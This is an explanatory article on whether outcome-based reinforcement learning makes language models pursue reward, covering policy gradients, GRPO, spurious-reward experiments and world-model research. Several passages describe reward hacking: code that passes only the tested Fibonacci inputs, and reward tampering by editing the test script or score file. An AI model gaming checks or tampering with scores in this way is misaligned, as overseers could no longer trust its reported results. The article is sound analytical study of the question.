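# Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning on Language Models That Already Model the World: Does It Make Them Pursue Reward?

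## Reinforcement learning, world models and the question about reward

Outcome-based reinforcement learning is the training method behind today's reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. The model makes several complete attempts at a problem, a grader scores the result of each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be as simple as an answer key. The method works well on mathematics and programming, but researchers have not settled whether a model trained this way comes to pursue the score, only gets better at the tasks, or does some mixture of the two.

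### From predicting text to scoring outcomes

Every such model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, gave George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, and the later training changed how the model used it.

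After pretraining, the first chatbots were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way and then, with small changes, ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The base model first imitated about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. People then compared pairs of answers for about 100,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model answered roughly another 100,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the algorithm shifted the language model towards the kind of answer that scored well.

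From there to 2026, the main changes were in the grader and the scale. In autumn 2024 the Tülu 3 team added a short stage, on about 10,000 prompts, in which a program rather than a reward model checked the answers. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made that stage central to the training recipe. Even so, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model, though he says the share has grown a good deal since. In March 2026 *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called the method the dominant paradigm for this kind of model, and in October *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) still described the typical reward as 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. DeepSeek ran its large stage on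 reasoning problems first and added general preference training only later. A stage like that, which rewards solving hard tasks before or apart from any safety training, is called capabilities-focused reinforcement learning.

### Policy, trajectory, reward, grader

The vocabulary comes from an older field, and Lambert introduces it with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat observes the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After much trial and error, the policy becomes something like "heater on below 70, off above".

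In a language model the observation is the text so far, the possible actions are the possible next tokens, and the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. A trajectory is one complete sampled attempt at a task. It includes the final answer, any calls to outside tools (running a program, say), and the chain of thought, which is the working that the model writes on its way to the answer. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background*, an online glossary to Lambert's textbook, traces chain of thought back to a prompt, "Let's think step by step"; reasoning models now produce such working without the prompt, sometimes thousands of tokens of it. For a prompt x and an attempt made of tokens y₁ to y_T, with no tools involved, the probability of the whole trajectory is a product:

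π(τ | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The reward r(τ) is the number that the training algorithm receives for a trajectory and uses to scale the update. The objective of training is to raise the average reward over the trajectories that the policy produces, J(π) = E[r(τ)]. The thermostat receives a reward at every moment, but a language model usually receives one for the entire response. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that this is odd for long problems, since the only feedback comes at the end of the reasoning and does not distinguish good steps from bad ones.

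A grader is whatever process turns a trajectory into a reward. It may be a person, a reward model of the kind used in RLHF, a language-model judge (a language model given instructions or a rubric for scoring another model's output), or a programmatic verifier (a fixed program). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists among the usual verifiers unit tests for code, exact-match answers for mathematics, and thresholds for how closely a model's outline of an object in an image overlaps the correct one. Training is outcome-based when the grader scores the end result and not the separate steps.

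### Model-free and model-based learning

Reinforcement learning comes in two broad forms. A model-free method raises the probability of whatever earned reward. A model-based method predicts the consequences of each available action and chooses based on those predictions. To do this, it needs a world model, meaning internal knowledge of how a situation will respond to actions. The "model" in both terms is this world model, not the language model. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv (2024) illustrate the difference with the journey home from work.

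Suppose a driver can go home over a bridge or by a ring road. The model-free driver keeps one number for each route, a summary of how past evenings went: 10 for the bridge and 6 for the ring road (the figures are only for illustration). After every trip the number for that route moves part of the way towards the latest result. Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, write the rule as follows, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1:

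new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Now the city closes the bridge and announces the closure on the radio. The driver still heads for the bridge, because no trip has yet gone badly. With α at 0.3 and a reward of 0 for each wasted trip, the bridge's value falls from 10 to 7 on the first evening and to 4.9 on the second, so the driver doesn't take the ring road, valued at 6, until the third. After the bridge reopens, the driver stays on the ring road, because the bridge's value remains 4.9 until the driver happens to cross it again.

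The model-based driver has a map with travel times. When this driver hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, they cross it out, compare the remaining routes and take the ring road the same evening. They go back to the bridge the day it reopens. This takes effort, because the driver has to search the map before every decision, and any error in the map carries over to the route. Using the number 10 takes little effort, but it doesn't record why the bridge was good, so a driver who relies on it cannot correct it by reasoning.

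Psychologists had a test for the difference long before computer scientists had the terms. Experimenters train rats to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive by giving the rats a drug that causes nausea after they eat it. They then offer the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers food. Drummond and Niv report that moderately trained rats press much less, which makes sense only if they press to get the food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. Drummond and Niv treat an action as goal-directed if it responds to changes in the outcome's value and in whether the action still produces that outcome. The same animal can show both kinds of control. In another experiment, rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain, and once they were full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

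This gives the word "pursue" a usable meaning. A system pursues an outcome if it chooses actions because it predicts they will lead to that outcome, so that it would act differently if it came to believe a different action would do so. A record of rewarded behaviour does not by itself show this, because an overtrained rat can earn rewards reliably while acting out of habit.

### The chain from intention to weight update

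Several steps separate what a designer wants from the change to a model's weights, and people use the word "reward" for nearly all of them. The designer has an intention and writes a task that expresses it more or less well. A grader evaluates the model's attempt, software converts the evaluation into a reward number, and the training algorithm uses that number to compute the weight update.

Lambert describes a coding task small enough to show every step. The prompt asks for a Python function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, where fib(0) = 0, fib(1) = 1 and each later number is the sum of the two before it. The grader is a unit test, a short program that checks whether the model's code returns 0 for fib(0), 1 for fib(1) and 55 for fib(10). The reward is 1 if all three checks pass and 0 otherwise. A system could aim to write a correct function, to pass the checks or to get the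 reward, and its code would sometimes differ depending on its aim.

| What the system aims at | What it would write or do |
|---|---|
| The designer's intention | A correct function that also runs fast enough for a programmer to use |
| The written task | Any function that returns the right number, however slowly |
| The grader's verdict | Any code that gives 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10 |
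| The reward number | Anything that leaves a 1 where the training software reads the score, including an edit to the test script or the score file |
| The weight update | Whatever it predicts will change its own weights in the direction it favours |

"Pursuing reward" can refer to any row of the table except the top one. The sample answer in the textbook shows a small gap between the top two rows. It is the usual recursive function, in which fib(n) calls itself for n − 1 and n − 2. It meets the written task exactly and earns a reward of 1, but fib(50) would set off about forty billion further calls, and the prompt did not mention speed. Almost nobody would say that this answer pursues reward, although people might well say so of a system that always kept to the letter of its instructions.

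Three lines of code that return 0, 1 and 55 for the tested inputs, and nonsense for every other input, also earn a 1. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Lambert remarks that most developers use verifiers without an extra reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in these domains. That seems fair for mathematics problems with an answer key, where a system can hardly pass the check without producing the answer. Three assertions are much easier to pass without a correct solution. To exploit them on purpose, though, a system needs some information about what they are. It may have seen the test file, or it may have to infer that a test of a Fibonacci function will probably include 0, 1 and 10.

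In practice, the reward number can differ from the verdict even when everything works as intended, though the two are easy to confuse here because a pass simply becomes a 1. Lambert lists the additions that developers make to the basic score: a small bonus for putting the reasoning in the right format, a reward for staying in one language, and a penalty for length. Two answers can therefore pass every test and still receive different numbers. A system that aims at the number would have a reason to avoid the length penalty, which a system that aims at passing the tests would lack. Reward tampering is an attempt to change the number without changing the answer, by rewriting the test script or the file that holds the score. It requires access that a well-built training environment does not give.

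The last link, the update, is also distinct from the reward, because the same reward can produce different updates. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* describes the usual algorithm as comparing each reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt passes, every attempt scores the average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. This is one reason many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Aiming at the update is the strangest of the aims. A system that cared about its own future weights might write a correct Fibonacci function and add an irrelevant comment, expecting the update to make the comment more likely along with the code.

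Reward-seeking means choosing behaviour because of what one believes the grader rewards, whatever the deeper reason for wanting the grader's approval. The term describes reasons, not results, so it overlaps only partly with reward hacking. A reward-seeking system that expects thorough tests will write the correct function, and a system with no notion of a grader may still produce the three-line cheat because something similar earned reward in the past. The correct function is compatible with every row of the table.

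### What the learning rule lacks and the model has

The algorithm that updates the weights is model-free. It takes a sampled trajectory and a number, and makes each token in the trajectory more or less likely, roughly in proportion to the number. It has no model of the task or of what the grader will accept, and it makes no predictions, much like a driver who keeps one figure per route instead of a map.

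When the policy is a thermostat, this mostly settles the question. The trained rule refers to the temperature and the heater. The reward of 1 shaped the rule but is not part of it, and the thermostat has no way to consider the reward. Lambert, like most writers in the field, describes a reinforcement learning agent as acting to maximise reward. For the thermostat, that phrase describes how training changes the rule, not what the rule represents.

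A language model begins the same procedure already trained on text about unit tests, exams, marking schemes and reinforcement learning. In its chain of thought it can write down which inputs a test is likely to check, compare two possible solutions against that guess, and submit the one it predicts will pass. This is model-based choice, but the model-free rule then strengthens or weakens the whole trajectory that contains it. Drummond and Niv describe two systems of control within one brain, with control going to whichever is more certain. Here, training software outside the model forms the habits by reinforcing the text and activations in which the planning happens.

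Outcome-based reinforcement learning could leave a model with many habits that happened to score well and make no reference to any grader. It could leave a steady disposition to carry out the written task. Or it could strengthen the model's planning, so that it generally works out what the grader accepts and then supplies it, even for graders it has never encountered. All three could earn the same rewards during training, but they would lead to different behavior if the grader, or the model's belief about the grader, changed before any further update. An influential argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal dates from 2022, before reasoning models existed. It remains an open question what a system that can plan comes to aim at when the rule that trains it cannot plan.

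## How a policy-gradient update gives credit to a whole response

Policy-gradient methods train reasoning models by estimating which small change to the weights would raise the average reward, then making that change. The short derivation of the basic rule shows how little information from the grader reaches the model and how one number becomes credit for thousands of tokens.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

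For a prompt x, the average reward is a sum over every response the model could write, with each response's reward weighted by its probability:

J = Σ π(τ | x) r(τ)

Write ∇ for the direction in which to nudge the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. The reward of a given response stays the same whatever the weights are, so only the probabilities move:

∇J = Σ r(τ) ∇π(τ | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, gets around the problem. It puts the probability back in front of each term, and the sum becomes an average over responses that the model samples:

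∇J = E[ r(τ) ∇log π(τ | x) ]

The probability of a response is a product with one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

∇J = E[ r(τ) × ( ∇log π(y₁ | x) + ∇log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ∇log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ) ]

In REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the training software samples a response and computes, for each token, the change to the model's weights that would make that token more likely in its context. It multiplies all these changes by the response's reward and takes a small step in the combined direction. It computes no such change for text returned by a tool, because the model did not choose that text.

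In a policy-gradient update, the reward only scales the gradient for the sampled response. If a proper Fibonacci function and a three-line cheat both earn a reward of 1, the update reinforces whichever one the model sampled.

### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

With rewards of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE strengthens every success and ignores every failure. It would be more informative to ask whether a response did better than expected, as the driver's learning rule does when it subtracts the old value of a route from the latest result. The algorithm can subtract any number b that doesn't depend on the sampled response, and the average update stays the same:

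E[ b ∇log π ] = b Σ ∇π = b ∇(Σ π) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the weights cannot change their sum. The number b is called a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage. If a model already passes a problem nine times in ten, a baseline of 0.9 gives a success an advantage of 0.1 and a failure an advantage of −0.9, so expected results no longer cause large swings in the updates.

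Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which predicts the final reward from the response so far. This lets credit differ from token to token. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over one sentence, the tokens in that sentence get most of the credit. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. Once this ratio has moved in the rewarded direction by more than a set margin, such as 20%, a limit called the clip removes any incentive to move it further.

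Training the critic takes a lot of computation because it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The critic is also hard to train when the grader scores only the finished response, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), because the critic has to learn the value of thousands of intermediate points from a single score.

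Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clip and drops the critic. The baseline is the familiar average over a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO also divides by the spread of their scores:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, with large groups, GRPO approaches the performance of an ideal policy gradient that has access to a true value function. This supports using the group average as a baseline, but GRPO still doesn't assign separate credit to each sentence in a response.

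### A group of eight

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one coding problem and two of them pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the push depends on how rare success was:

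| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The update raises a response's probability most when that response is the only one sampled that succeeds. This helps when the model has just found the solution to a hard problem, but it also reinforces lucky guesses and responses that exploit a hole in the tests.

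Every token of a response then receives that response's advantage. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes the advantage with an index for the token's position, but the formula beside it contains only the group's rewards, so position makes no difference. Some versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. This penalty varies by token according to how far the token's probability has moved, regardless of whether the token helped. The objective also averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a failing 4,000-token answer gets an eighth of the weight of a token in a failing 500-token answer.

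Suppose one of the two passing answers includes the sentence "The tests will probably check small values of n", and the model then writes the same correct function it would have written without that sentence. The sentence still gets +1.73, the same credit as the line of code that made the function correct. The update makes the sentence's tokens slightly more likely in similar contexts.

### Thoughts that only accompany success

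This rule is crude for a single response but fairer over many samples. The model draws each token at random from its own distribution, so every token is in effect a small randomised experiment. Among responses that are identical up to some point, only chance decides which ones continue with the sentence about the tests. If the sentence has no effect on what follows, passes will on average be as common after it as after the alternatives, and the pushes will cancel. In the group of eight, if one of the two passing answers and three of the six failing ones contain the sentence, the net push is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding.

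A single group rarely balances like this. If both passing answers happen to contain the sentence and only two failing ones do, it gets a net push of about +2.3 without having helped. As a rough calculation, suppose that two answers in eight pass and half of all answers contain the sentence. The net push on a sentence that has no effect then varies between groups with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so over 100 groups chance typically adds up to a push of about 14 in either direction. A sentence that tripled the chance of passing, from one in eight to three in eight, would get a total push of about 115 over the same groups, well above the noise. One that raised it from 24% to 26% would get about 9. That small effect would need more than 200 groups just to equal the noise, and about 6,000 if the sentence appeared in only one answer in a hundred.

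Meanwhile, the frequency of the sentence drifts. If it drifts close to zero, the model stops writing the sentence, and training has no samples from which to correct the drift. If it drifts upwards, only a penalty that the sentence incurs, such as one for length, pushes it back down. A habit that is useful on one task can also spread to others, because the model uses the same weights for every task. Thinking about the tests may help on vaguely worded coding problems and then appear on mathematics problems, where it makes no difference.

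So when a trained model writes about its grader, policy-gradient updates could explain this in at least two ways. The thought may have helped the model score, in which case training will have steadily favoured it. Or it may have happened to appear in successful responses for a while and never been trained away. The frequency of such thoughts can't distinguish these explanations. One would have to remove the thought, let the model continue, and see whether the score falls.

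### Long tasks and finer credit

Assigning credit gets harder when the model acts as an agent over many turns. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model writes some thinking, calls a tool and receives an observation at each turn, then gives an answer after the last one. The whole trajectory earns a single reward of 0 or 1, so a wasted search in turn 3 gets the same credit as the decisive search in turn 17.

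Researchers have mostly used fairly short tasks to test methods that assign credit to smaller parts of a response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, reports tests on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, while software engineering agents routinely run for 50 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. The survey argues that assigning separate credit to each turn at that length takes a lot of computation and is statistically unreliable.

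The most direct remedy is to reward individual steps. One way to do this is with a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of a solution. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, lists versions for general agents and for software engineering. But someone has to supply the judgements the network learns from, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, as with any learned grader. If the grader reads the model's reasoning, it also puts pressure on what the model writes in that reasoning, as well as on what the model does.

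A second approach is to estimate, at intermediate points, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and to credit each step with the change. PPO's critic does this, and *GraphHCA* (2026) gives its expense at the scale of language models as a reason to look elsewhere. The alternatives published in 2026 try to get the same information more cheaply:

- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does without a critic and uses what the software knows once the attempt is over to refine the value of each step. This takes an extra pass through the model, which *GraphHCA* timed at about 10 seconds, the slowest of the methods it compared.
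- *GraphHCA* avoids the extra pass by estimating one number for each situation, the chance of success from there. A step earns credit according to the ratio between the chance after it and the chance before it.
- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes whole-episode credit with step-level comparisons, which are finer but noisier. How surprising the model's own text was at a step, relative to the rest of the attempt, sets the mixture. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop (simulated shopping), though only with small models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

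Outcome-only training may still work. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in some settings, learning from the final outcome is harder than learning with supervision of the intermediate steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with sequence length. That factor could still be very large for a response of thousands of tokens.

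### Training on rewards that carry no information

If one number per response is such a weak signal, it is fair to ask how much of the improvement comes from the signal at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on a standard set of mathematics problems, changing only the rule that decided which answers earned a 1. Before training the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. These were the gains:

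| An answer earns 1 if … | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| it is correct | +29.1 |
| it matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | +27.1 |
| it matches a label chosen because it is wrong | +24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | +13.8 |

A reward decided by a coin flip gives the model no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with at most 35% for answers without code. After training with the spurious rewards, the model wrote code in at least 90% of its answers. Forcing the original model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its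 score to 64.4% without any training.

The effect mostly disappeared on other models. Spurious rewards generally left scores flat or lowered them on Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, and the two OLMo models improved substantially only when correct answers were rewarded. An instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it did worse when it used code than when it didn't, so reinforcing that habit did not help.

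Random advantages average out to zero, so the consistent direction of training on random rewards can't come from correct answers being rewarded more often by chance. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping instead. They show that it can leave a non-zero average update even when the rewards are noise, and they think it favours whatever the model was already inclined to write. When they turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, although some unclipped runs improved or got worse by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

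The size of these gains may be overstated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that studies of this kind measure gains from a weak starting point, and that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao's team reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt alone lifted Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500. Memorisation may also explain some of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to test questions that had leaked into training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) interprets the gains as training that activates memorised answers. Shao's results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are consistent with this explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written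 after the knowledge cutoff of all the models, weak and spurious rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

Under correct rewards, but not under noise, the model's use of code also rose and then fell as its plain-language reasoning improved, and gains persisted even when Shao and colleagues gave no reward to any answer containing Python. The experiments show that a large, systematic change in behaviour can follow training even if the grader didn't favour that behaviour, though they don't show that rewards are irrelevant. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that such gains need not reflect genuine improvements in capability. The same caution applies to a model that writes more about tests and graders after training.

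### Whether the training adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked a related question with correct rewards: can the trained model solve any problem that the base model could not? They gave each model k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 counts nearly every problem that the model has a real chance of solving, since even with a 2% chance per attempt, it would succeed at least once 99% of the time.

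The study compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on six mathematics benchmarks, with further tests in coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. A model trained instead to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

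To check whether base models reach correct answers by lucky guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained one. Their evidence that base models could already produce the trained models' solutions is weaker. It includes a comparison of the probabilities the base model assigns to those solutions, but for only two problems. They left open whether more training, or tasks with many turns, would change the results.

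Later work has mostly qualified the claim. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had never solved became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when the model gains new problems. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems the model could already solve lowered it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) adds that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but prolonged training can widen it.

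*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting point. Applied directly to the base model, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but after a stage of imitating example solutions it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. The first result is in tension with Yue's mathematics results, which also came from models trained directly from the base. Part of the difference may be that base models need more than 32 attempts to catch up. *KARL* (2026), which trained search agents, leaves the same doubt. It reports that the trained model did better in two attempts than its base in sixteen, which is a large gain but doesn't show what the base model would do in several hundred.

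The strongest case that training adds new ability comes from tasks with tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead over its base model widened as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of what Yue saw in mathematics. But the mechanism it describes is still reweighting. Training shifted the agent towards existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, mainly in how it used the information it had retrieved.

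A simple calculation suggests why the two descriptions are compatible. If a base model independently gets each of a task's ten steps right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the task about one time in three. The base model could already do each step, but almost nobody would have seen it complete the task.

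Training therefore doesn't need to create the pursuit of a grader's approval from scratch. The pretrained model would only need to guess occasionally what the grader checks and act on the guess in a way that raises the score. An update that makes each of those steps slightly more likely can make a rare sequence common.

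## What a pretrained model knows and can plan before reinforcement learning

To deliberately seek a grader's approval, a language model would have to know that graders exist, predict what a particular grader will accept, and use that prediction to choose what it writes. Pretraining text describes graders at length, so a pretrained model almost certainly knows about them. It is less clear how well a network trained to continue text can predict consequences, or how much those predictions affect its behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from smaller networks that learned board games, planetary orbits and box-pushing puzzles, where researchers can check whether each prediction is correct.

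### What counts as a world model

People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the results of actions among the things called world models. It adds that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment.

A network can represent a situation without being able to predict how it will change, and this difference matters for planning. In the Fibonacci task, a network could encode that the grader runs three checks without being able to predict that a function returning 54 for fib(10) would fail one of them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "world model" for a model that can make such predictions, because an agent can plan with it.

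The best-known early evidence that a network can represent the world behind its training data comes from Li and colleagues. In 2022 they trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They could still recover where the pieces stood with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input). When they edited the activations that encoded a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

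In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that several descriptions of the board may be readable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. They instead tested how a trained network learns something new. They gave each Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled the rest. If the network uses the board position, it should give the same label to two different orders of moves that lead to the same position.

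The transformer did badly on this test, even though its top-ranked move was legal more than 99% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, the same as a transformer with no Othello training. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, against 0.84 for the untrained one. Vafa and colleagues also trained Mamba models, another type of network, to reconstruct the board after the models had learned to predict Othello moves. The reconstructed boards often had misplaced pieces but still allowed the right set of legal moves. All the networks tested, including the transformer, tended to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. The networks seemed to have kept little about the board beyond what they needed to choose the next move. Even so, after further training, the pretrained transformer identified which colour held more squares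 with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the one that started from scratch.

Their physics experiment gave a starker result. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position, which it did almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses of the planet and its star and the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. They ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and it found a nonsensical law of gravity, with a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same program found Newton's law when given predictions based on the true masses and positions, so the method was sound.

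Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the full path of a planet and the force at ten of 450 moments, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text must contain Newton's law many times over. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed partly because they did not recognise the quantity. The test was also small, and stronger models have since replaced all three. Still, a model that can recite a law can fail to apply it to a problem where it holds.

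### Why a capable agent must encode predictions

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at many tasks. In their proof, an observer offers an agent a choice between two goals and watches which one it pursues. For example, if a lever sometimes lights a lamp, the agent can aim for at most k lights in n pulls, or for more than k. An agent that is good at reaching its goals will choose the one it is more likely to achieve. By raising k until the choice changes, the observer can work out how often the lever lights the lamp, using only the agent's choices.

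The proof turns this into a bound on the error. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a given result, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Let n be the number of sub-goals the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ its highest failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Agents that can complete longer tasks must encode more accurate predictions. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the estimate could be off by up to 0.37 when the agent manages five sub-goals, about 0.11 when it manages 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 when it manages 201. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agent learned to reach longer goals, even though it failed completely at some of them.

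Richens and colleagues prove that agents that only have to bring about an immediate result are an exception, because such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also limit their claim in two ways. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, an assumption that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

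The theorem is compatible with Vafa's results. The orbit network had one narrow task, and the theorem does not imply anything about what such a system must learn. A language model that can carry out many kinds of long task must have learned a good deal about how its actions affect those tasks, but its knowledge will be uneven. Programmatic graders are probably among the things it predicts best. A unit test is short and behaves the same way every time, and public code contains many tests alongside the programs they check. Human raters and reward models are harder to predict because neither follows a written rule.

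### Planning in a chain of thought

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by that evaluation when acting. This definition does not require a separate world model.

A model can do all of this in words in its chain of thought. Given the Fibonacci task, it might first propose the usual recursive function, then predict that fib(10) will take 177 calls, which is fast enough, but that a test of fib(50) would take too long. It might propose a loop instead, compare the two, and choose the loop. Before answering, it might trace the loop, notice that fib(0) returns 1, and correct the starting value.

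DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, published in 2020, plans in a more rigid way, because every move goes through a search procedure that programmers wrote. MuZero learns an explicit model of the game, and the search uses that model to simulate many possible continuations. A value function, which estimates how good a position is, scores the results, and the program picks the move with the best long-run prospects.

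In a chain of thought, one network proposes the options, predicts their results and judges them, so a mistake in its knowledge can affect all three. It usually considers a handful of options, while MuZero considers many, and it can skip the predictions. Its final answer can also differ from the option that the reasoning favoured. But the model can reason about anything it has read about, including a test script, without anyone building a simulator for it. A model with tools can also run its code and look at the result instead of predicting it.

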